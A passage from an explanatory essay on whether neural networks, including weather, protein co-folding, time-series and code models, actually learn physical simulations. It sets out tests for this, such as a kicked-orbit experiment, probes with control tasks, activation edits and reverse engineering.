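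The forward models also lack the butterfly effect. In the real atmosphere, the smallest errors grow fastest and then spread to larger scales, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, however good the measurements. In the networks, small and large errors grew at the same moderate rate. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) likewise reports that four recent models poorly reproduce the fast early growth of very small errors.

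Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace all this to training data that leave out fast, small-scale motion. They tested this on Lorenz 96, a toy atmosphere in which 8 slow variables interact with 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast well and could run backwards. Networks trained on every variable at every time step showed something like the butterfly effect and blew up when run backwards, as the true equations do, but these networks' forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

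Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. The version that advances 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that advances one hour at a time does so for only 2 days, but its errors grow more like those of a physics-based model. This comparison is less controlled than the one in Lorenz 96, where leaving out the fast variables made a difference even at the same time step. The hourly version of Pangu-Weather has to run 24 times as often, and each run can add error.

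The accurate weather models are coarse simulators. They follow a smoother system than the real atmosphere and capture only the average effects of small-scale motion. The training loss rewards this smoothing in large-scale weather forecasting, but it could be a handicap for climate, where small effects add up over decades. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models could reproduce the climate since 1979 about as well as a conventional model, but some underestimated the warming, and their predictions diverged in tests outside the range of the training data.

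### Proteins with damaged binding sites

Co-folding models such as AlphaFold 3 predict how a protein folds together with a ligand, a smaller molecule that binds to it. They learn from experimentally measured structures and produce new ones by gradually removing noise from random atom positions. The result is a static structure, with no update rule to look for, so the comparable question is whether the model uses the forces between atoms, which determine the real structure.

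Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this by damaging binding sites. The protein CDK2 holds ATP, a negatively charged molecule, in a pocket with positively charged parts. They replaced the 11 amino acids that touch ATP in three ways: with glycine, which has almost no side chain; with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket; and with amino acids of opposite character. All four models still tended to put ATP in or near the original pocket, sometimes with atoms overlapping.

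They repeated the test with AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. It placed the ligand correctly in 78% of the undamaged complexes that it predicted with high confidence. After the damage, it still put the ligand in the original position in 42% to 52% of cases.

Not all of these predictions are wrong. Masters and colleagues also ran physical simulations, in which ATP bound to the normal pocket 61% of the time and to the glycine version 42%. It never bound in the filled and reversed pockets, so only those two tests are convincing. In another test, they altered glucose step by step to make it bind less well. The model Chai-1 moved the glucose out of its pocket after the first change. Masters and colleagues describe this as the expected response, but in their simulation the altered glucose still bound 81% of the time.

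The models' inputs partly explain this. Most of the models look up related proteins in a database before predicting a structure. A protein with 11 altered amino acids still has the same relatives, so much of the input is unchanged. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* also reports that accuracy depends strongly on how similar a complex is to those in the training data.

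Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, examined how often a newer model, Boltz-2, would generate each structure. Real proteins move between shapes, and the share of time they spend in each depends on its energy. In experiments, the small protein chignolin is unfolded about 45% of the time, but Boltz-2 gave it a 0.0025% chance of leaving its folded shape. If that were a physical probability, the folded shape would be more stable than the unfolded one by 10.6 units of thermal energy, when the true difference is about 0.2.

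Other results suggest that Boltz-2 has learned something about how proteins move. For the protein Src, it produced only the inactive shape, but the parts that varied most between samples were the ones that move when Src becomes active. It also moved one drug to a second pocket when another drug occupied the first, as happens in reality. But the training data included crystal structures of these drugs in those pockets, so the model could be recalling them. In a third protein, Boltz-2 put a ligand in a false position 7.9% of the time. A physical energy calculation did not support that position, and Hasyim suspects that the model carried it over from other molecules that bind at the same site.

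### Copying earlier patterns

Time-series foundation models train on many kinds of measurements and can forecast a new series without further training. Some, such as Amazon's Chronos, divide the values into bins and predict the next bin, as the orbit networks did. *Context parroting* (2025) compares leading foundation models with a simple method that finds the earlier stretch of the series most like the latest one and copies what came next. The simple method forecast dynamical systems better than the foundation models did.

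The circular orbit from the beginning shows why copying works so well. One orbit takes 31.4 records, so after five orbits the planet is almost exactly where it was 157 records earlier. Copying that earlier position misplaces the planet by 0.016 astronomical units, about one bin. Forecasts more than 157 records ahead have to copy earlier forecasts, which adds the same error every five orbits, but the error is still only about 0.11 units at 1,000 records. The method uses neither a force law nor an ellipse, yet its forecasts look like those of a good simulator. It fails if the planet has not completed an orbit or if something disturbs the planet.

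Copying also works for a while in chaotic systems. In the logistic map, a series of 1,000 values usually contains one within about 0.001 of the present value. The value that followed it is a good prediction for the next step, but the error doubles at each step on average, so the forecast is useless after about nine steps. According to *Context parroting*, a model that can't beat this method has arguably not learned the system's physics. Beating it doesn't prove that a model has learned the physics, since better heuristics exist.

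Language models can forecast from numbers in a prompt too. In 2024, Toni Liu and colleagues prompted Llama 2 with series from several dynamical systems, without naming the systems, and found that its predictions of the next value improved steadily as the series got longer. The improvement is consistent with the model working out the rule from the data, but a longer series also contains closer matches to copy.

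### Language models that trace programs and text worlds

Program code gives a language model an unusually clear record of a changing state. *CWM* (2025), by Meta's FAIR CodeGen team, presents a language model with 32 billion weights called Code World Model. Besides ordinary code, its training data included records of what happened when programs ran. For a program of three lines, such a record might look like this:

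| Line of code | Variables afterwards |
|---|---|
| x = 3 | x = 3 |
| y = x * x | x = 3, y = 9 |
| x = y − 1 | x = 8, y = 9 |

The right-hand column is the state and the line of code specifies the update, so predicting the next token of the record requires computing one short step. The same kind of supervision made parity easy to learn. The team reports that the model can simulate Python code step by step. The model was also trained with reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of next-token prediction.

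Such a model learns to simulate the Python interpreter. Given a program that computes a planet's orbit, it could in principle work out the planet's position line by line, but the law of gravitation would come from the prompt. Most of the state would also be in the written text, where a person can read and change it.

Text games test whether a model can also supply the rules of everyday life. In 2024, Ruoyao Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of the objects in a game with their properties, then an action, and asked for the new list. When the action or the passing of time changed something important, GPT-4 was right at most 59.9% of the time. At that rate, if errors are independent, only 0.6% of games would still be correct after ten such steps. GPT-4 is several generations old, so its accuracy here is a poor guide to current models, but errors compound in those too. Under the same assumption,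 a model that is right 99% of the time would get through 100 steps without an error in only 37% of games.

### When the model writes the simulation

A current chatbot asked for a planet's position 1,000 records ahead can avoid most of these problems by writing a program. A loop that applies the update formula takes perhaps a hundred tokens, compared with 2,000 for writing out every position. An ordinary computer then runs the loop with about 15 digits of precision and returns the answer.

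The user gets a real simulation, but the network's weights don't have to hold one. The running program meets the intervention condition, because halving the planet's velocity in it changes every later position accordingly. Overwriting the network's activations during the run doesn't change the orbit, since the planet's state is in the computer's memory, where the program updates it.

The weights still have to contain the law of gravitation, a method for turning it into steps, and the ability to find the right starting values in the question. Errors in any of these can be as damaging as errors in a rollout, because the computer runs a wrong program exactly as written. For example, a common beginner's method moves the planet in a straight line at its current velocity during each step. With the interval used earlier, this puts the planet 2% too far from the star after a single record.

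A model can learn to write such programs from textbooks and code even if it cannot track a planet in its activations. Reinforcement learning with tools rewards a correct answer whether the network or a tool computed it, so it may even weaken the incentive to simulate inside the network.

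## How to test whether a model has learned a simulation

A network that fits ellipses, a network that computes forces and a chatbot that writes an orbit program can all give the same correct position for an orbiting body. To tell them apart, a tester needs a precise claim and inputs on which they give different answers. The kind of evidence needed depends on whether the claim is about capacity, incentive or outcome.

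### Evidence for each claim

Weights that carry out a simulation, such as those of the force network with about 700 hidden units described earlier, prove a capacity claim for networks of that size. A lower bound disproves the claim for networks within certain limits by showing that none of them can carry out the simulation. Neither kind of evidence involves training.

An incentive claim needs an estimate of how much loss the simulation saves on the actual training data, compared with the best available heuristic. Suppose that one recorded orbit in a thousand gets a kick halfway through, so that one token in 2,000 comes after a kick. A predictor with no idea where the planet went would spread its probability evenly over all 7,000 bins, at a loss of ln 7,000, or 8.85 nats per token. A simulation that narrows the position to three bins has a loss of 1.10. Averaged over the whole dataset, it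 saves

(8.85 − 1.10) ÷ 2,000 ≈ 0.004 nats per token

But a program that repeats the planet's last displacement already narrows the position to about seven bins, which gives a loss of 1.95 nats. Compared with that program, the simulation lowers the loss by only 0.0004 nats, about a ninth as much. If no orbit in the training data gets a kick, the ability to handle kicks doesn't lower the training loss.

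An outcome claim can only be tested on the trained network, though people often support one with evidence about capacity or incentive. The theorem that transformers can carry out any computation by writing enough tokens concerns capacity, and it leaves open whether training on almanacs produces a network that calculates orbits. Arguments that good prediction requires modelling the causes of a text concern incentive. Neither kind of evidence is enough, because networks have failed to learn parity even though suitable weights exist and computing it would lower the loss.

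A network may be able to represent a simulation even if training fails to produce it. A successful run does not show that the loss rewarded the simulation, because weight decay or the network's design may have favoured it over a heuristic with the same loss. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar error in studies of activations, where researchers decode a quantity from a network and report that the network computes it.

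### "A larger model would do it"

When a network fails a test, someone usually replies that a larger one would pass. If the reply gives no size, amount of data or date, no experiment can count against it. It also assumes that the network failed for lack of capacity. If a heuristic predicts the training data as well as a simulation does, training favors the simulation no more in a larger network than in a smaller one. A 17-fold increase in size made no difference to Detkov and Thomson's networks, for example, but they learned general rules after a change in the training method.

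A reply with numbers is much more useful because it can be shown to be wrong. For example, Liu and colleagues fitted a formula for how well a network learns the order of its coordinate bins. For 7,000 bins, it implies that about 6.4 million training tokens are enough for an R² of 0.999, but the orbit network of Vafa and colleagues trained on 20 billion tokens and reached only 0.86. The formula came from a simpler task with at most 1,024 bins and about 100,000 tokens, and it evidently does not extend to the orbit network.

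A testable version of the reply might be that a network with a billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens of undisturbed orbits, will correctly predict a kicked planet's motion for 12 records in at least four of five training runs.

### A planet that gets a kick

The first step is to write down the simulation and what it predicts. Take a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1, with GM = 1, so that its speed is also 1. At record 50 a kick raises its speed by 10% without changing its direction. Its energy per unit of mass is then

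v²/2 − GM/r = 1.1²/2 − 1 = −0.395

Half the long axis of the new ellipse is GM divided by twice the size of this energy, or 1.266. The planet now gets as far as 2 × 1.266 − 1 = 1.53 from the star, and one orbit takes 2π × 1.266^1.5 = 8.95 units of time instead of 6.28.

The next step is to write down the strongest rival methods and work out where they disagree with the simulation. Suppose the network receives the positions up to record 60 and generates the next 12. At record 72 the planet is almost at its farthest point. With exact coordinates, the candidates give these results:

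| Method | Distance from the star at record 72 | Error in position |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the planet where it was at record 60 | 1.28 | 1.69 |
| Repeat the last displacement | 2.78 | 1.55 |
| Copy what followed the closest position before the kick | 1.00 | 1.47 |
| Continue the ellipse from before the kick | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| Fit a new ellipse to the positions after the kick | 1.53 | 0 |
| Compute the force from the two latest positions | 1.53 | under 0.01 |

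The kick separates programs that rely on the old orbit from programs that use the planet's latest motion, but it can't separate the force program from one that discards the old positions and fits a new ellipse. To tell these two apart, a tester would need a disturbance that keeps acting, such as a second star. The network would also need to receive that star's position and to have trained on systems with two stars. Otherwise, its failure would be little evidence of how it handles systems with one star.

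Ten records follow the kick because the positions are rounded into bins. Rounding can cause a 7% error in a velocity calculated from two positions, which is nearly as large as the kick. Over ten records, the same rounding causes an error of less than 1%.

The tester has to set the pass mark before running the network, and the table shows that a reasonable-sounding one can easily be too lenient. A rule that passes any network whose planet ends up at a distance from the star closer to 1.53 than to 1.00 would pass a network that never moves the planet after record 60. Requiring a position error of less than 0.1 is better, since every method that ignores the new orbit has a much larger error. In the study of swinging lamps, Li and colleagues likewise required each result, at every size of swing, to be closer to the true value than to the value predicted by a simpler rival theory.

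A good test input is also new in only one respect. The orbits in Liu and colleagues' training data had elongations from 0 to 0.8 and half-axes from 0.5 to 2. The new orbit, with an elongation of 0.21 and a half-axis of 1.27, is well within those ranges, so only the change from one orbit to another is new. A simple control is to delete the records from before the kick and give the network only records 50 to 60, which look like the start of an ordinary orbit. If the network predicts the new orbit correctly from these records but not from the full list, it can predict that orbit and fails on the full list because it still uses positions from before the kick.

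The tester should also vary the kick. If the planet loses 10% of its speed, it falls inward to a distance of 0.68 and completes an orbit in 4.84 units of time, so a network that had learned to move every kicked planet outward would fail. Christou and colleagues built their planetary tests in matched pairs that differ in one parameter, such as the star's mass, and share every other random choice. Any difference between the forecasts in a pair then comes from that parameter.

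Finally, one trained network is a single sample of what the training recipe can produce. Even if five out of five runs fail, the recipe's true success rate could be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. Repeating the test at several network sizes shows whether failures become rarer as networks grow, and is the fairest way to check the reply about larger models.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

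High accuracy on new examples similar to the training data is the easiest evidence to collect, but it is also the weakest. A model can score well without simulating if a heuristic works on all such examples, as ellipse fitting does on undisturbed orbits. Less often, a network that simulates correctly scores badly on long forecasts because small errors build up.

Out-of-distribution tests are stronger if the rivals fail on the new inputs. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) reports a striking success. The researchers trained small transformers on the rule

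next x = r · x · (1 − x)

with values of r between 2 and 3. In that range every sequence settles down to a single value, so "it settles down" is a heuristic that never fails in training. Above 3 the true sequences start to alternate between two values, then four, then eight, and eventually become chaotic. A transformer with 8,304 weights reproduced these doublings up to a cycle of 128 values. The ranges of r between successive doublings shrink by a factor that approaches 4.6692, and the transformer's own sequences gave 4.6687. When the researchers broke the link between each r and its sequence in the training data, the effect disappeared.

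This convincingly rules out the heuristic, but the extrapolation was easier than it looks. The starting values covered the whole range of x, and the next value is proportional to r, so the networks only had to extend a straight line. They also received r and x as plain numbers and were trained on squared error instead of log loss. The same paper cites other recent experiments in which transformers failed to predict a system's collapse outside the training range.

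A model can fail out of distribution for reasons unrelated to the dynamics. If no training orbit went beyond 40 astronomical units, the vectors for the outer bins still have their random starting values, so the network can't make use of a position at 45 units, whatever it has learned about gravity. The kicked orbit avoids this problem because all its positions appeared in training.

### Probes and control tasks

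A probe that reads a quantity accurately may have learned the task itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on a second task that the network could not have learned. The real task was to label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb or other part of speech, using the activations of the language model ELMo. In the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can solve this only by memorising words. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

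| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the larger one could have reached nearly the same accuracy by memorising. The comparison can also change which part of a network seems most informative. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

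A control task rules out only the shortcut it was designed for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer correctly when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed by recognising their position in the text. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so position alone doesn't explain their success.

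For the orbit, a good control is a smooth but false force law, such as a force inversely proportional to distance instead of distance squared. If the probe predicts the false force as accurately as the true one, the network's activations contain the distance, and the probe is computing the force from it. Assigning a random "force" to each small patch of space is a weaker control. The true force varies smoothly, unlike random numbers, so a probe could fail to predict the random forces and still be computing the true force from the planet's position.

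Control tasks can also mislead in the other direction. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that another test had ranked as the most selective scored 74.5% on random labels, which would have made it the least selective. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations contain nothing that helps with a random task. Activations that clearly identify each word make random labels easier to look up, so a high score on those labels can reflect the network rather than a fault in the probe.

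Other comparisons are easy to run. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social reasoning in a dead salmon. The paper recommends running the same analysis on networks with random weights, networks with some layers reset, and partly trained networks. Probing the raw input is also useful. When Internò and colleagues probed their orbit network for the force, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force when taken from the network's activations and 0.45 when taken from the input. The network had therefore made the force much easier to recover, but this does not show that it used the force to make predictions.

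### Editing what the network stores

*Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (Bao, August 2026) uses edits to test whether a video model relies on the energy of a pendulum. The model, DreamerV3, compresses video frames into an internal state and learns to predict how that state changes, so it is not strictly a next-token predictor. After seeing some frames, it can continue predicting without any more. Bao trained it only on video of a swinging pendulum, with no information about angles, speeds or energy.

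Without friction, a pendulum's energy stays the same throughout a swing but differs between wide and narrow swings. Bao searched the model's activations for a quantity C with this property, by minimising

(average variance of C within a trajectory) ÷ (total variance of C)

In three trained models, the quantity this search found correlated with the true energy at 0.967 to 0.975. That alone would be weak evidence, because the correlation ranged from 0.17 to 0.91 in six models with random weights. Four of those six exceeded 0.7, the threshold Bao had carried over from earlier experiments.

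The better control was a pendulum with friction, which loses energy over time. Bao trained three more models on it in the same way and ran the same search on them. The best candidates it found varied about 2,400 times as much within a trajectory and hardly correlated with energy. The search therefore does not produce a conserved quantity from just any trained model.

When the frictionless models ran on their own predictions, C began to drift. Bao pushed it back at every step with the edit

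**z** ← **z** − α · (C(**z**) − C₀) · ∇C / |∇C|²

**z** is the part of the internal state that Bao analysed, C₀ is the initial value of C, ∇C is the direction in which C rises fastest, and α sets how much of the drift the edit removes. At the strongest setting, the edit reduced the error over 50 steps by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three models. Holding a randomly chosen quantity constant raised the error by a median of 53.9%. In the models trained with friction, correcting their own best candidate changed the error by only 0.5%.

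These results suggest that the models' dynamics depend on something close to energy, but the effect is small and less specific to the learned quantity in one model than in the other two. Three of the 20 random quantities did better than the learned one in that model, while none did in the others, and the best of the three cut the error by 21.9%. Bao also used the same 52 trajectories to find C and to test the edits. Energy is also only part of a pendulum's state, since it determines how wide the pendulum swings but not where it is in the swing.

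A similar test for planets uses the kicked orbit, whose energy should stay at −0.5 until record 50, then jump to −0.395 and stay there. A more direct test gives the network an orbit without a kick and edits the activations so that they decode to a speed of 1.1. If the network uses the stored speed, it should predict that the planet will move out to a distance of 1.53.

The edit would have to last, though. The network may recalculate its state at every record, as the grid transformers described earlier do, and this could erase the edit even if the network has learned a simulation. *RolloutFaith* (2026) points out that most tests of world models don't measure how one internal change affects later predictions. A fair test of a transformer would repeat the edit at every record until the generated positions reflect the new speed.

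Edits also give false positives. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how changing activations along one direction can alter the output through a pathway the network does not normally use. Such a direction combines a part that tracks the quantity but does not affect the output with a part that affects the output but normally stays the same. If an edit works only when both parts change together, the network was probably not using the quantity that way. Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted decoders are another risk.

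A successful edit should change the intended quantity and leave the rest of the state intact, as *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) emphasises. An edit to the planet's speed would prove little if it also moved the planet. A random edit of the same size is a useful comparison, because almost any large enough disturbance changes the predictions.

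False negatives arise when a network computes the same thing in several places and the rest of the network makes up for the edited part. The editing method itself may also fail. When a change that ought to have an effect has none, *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions* (2026) sensibly treats the result as a failure of the instrument and draws no conclusion about the network.

### Fine-tuning tests

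Fine-tuning tests such as the inductive bias probe can fail networks that contain the relevant quantity. Internò and colleagues argue that this happened with the forces on planets. One reason may be that every star in the fine-tuning data they reproduced had the same mass, so the network could forget how to handle other stars without increasing its error on that data.

The same study contains a clear false positive. Internò and colleagues trained four networks to predict a simulated supernova, and all of them predicted it badly. Readouts from the frozen networks could not recover the energy of the gas in new cases, and even the best network had an error of about 140%. Full fine-tuning cut the error to 18% and raised the correlation to 0.71, because the network learned the energy during the test.

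A tester can check whether the earlier training helped by fine-tuning a network with random weights on the same examples. If this network does as well as the pretrained one, the earlier training didn't improve the result. The hand-built control network suggested earlier would reveal false negatives, where the test misses a simulation that the network contains.

### Reverse engineering

The most informative method is to work out the algorithm itself. Kantamneni and colleagues offer a practical way to start. They list the methods that could solve the task, work out a quantity that each method has to compute along the way, and look for those quantities in the network. They then ask four questions:

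1. Can a probe read the quantity from the activations?
2. Do networks that encode it better also predict better?
3. Does the quantity account for most of the variation in some set of activations?
4. Does changing it change the output as the method implies?

Only the fourth question tests use directly, and as mentioned earlier, only 4 of 25 networks fully passed it in a simple test task.

Failing to find a quantity in a network does not always mean the network lacks the method. In the simplest task that Kantamneni and colleagues studied, y is always w times x. Given one pair (x₁, y₁) and a new x₂, a network can compute w = y₁/x₁ and multiply it by x₂. It can also compute x₂/x₁ and multiply that by y₁, which gives the same answer without computing w.

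False positives arise because many explanations can fit the same behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites exhaustive searches of very small networks that found many incompatible algorithms for the same behaviour, some of them in random networks. A proposed algorithm is more convincing if it predicts the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers, especially on inputs that the investigators did not use to find it. Full reverse engineering is slow and so far has worked mainly on small networks and narrow tasks.

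### Results that would settle the orbit case

For the claim that a network predicts from the planet's latest motion, the possible results of the kick test point in different directions:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Follows the new orbit after kicks of several sizes | The network uses the planet's latest motion |
| Ends near radius 1 with the full list, but follows the new orbit from records 50 to 60 alone | It can predict the orbit, but relies on outdated positions |
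| Ends near radius 1 with the full list, and fails from records 50 to 60 alone | It needs a long record of the same orbit |
| Gets neither orbit right, with errors that match none of the rivals | The test is inconclusive, and the list of rivals is incomplete |

The evidence for a simulation would be strong if a network followed the new orbit after a kick in most training runs, and if editing its stored speed produced the same path with no kick in the data. Random edits of the same size would have to fail to produce that path. A table of stored orbits could pass the first test if it happened to contain the new orbit, but it would need entries for every kick and every edit, so varying both at random soon makes a table an implausible explanation.

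The evidence against a learned simulation would be strong if the planet stayed near radius 1 in nearly every run, at every size tested, while a network with weights set by hand to run the force program passed the same test. The trained network's errors would then match those of a particular rival, which is better evidence than failure alone. The result would count only against the claim about kicked planets, because a network that continues old ellipses accurately may still simulate undisturbed orbits.
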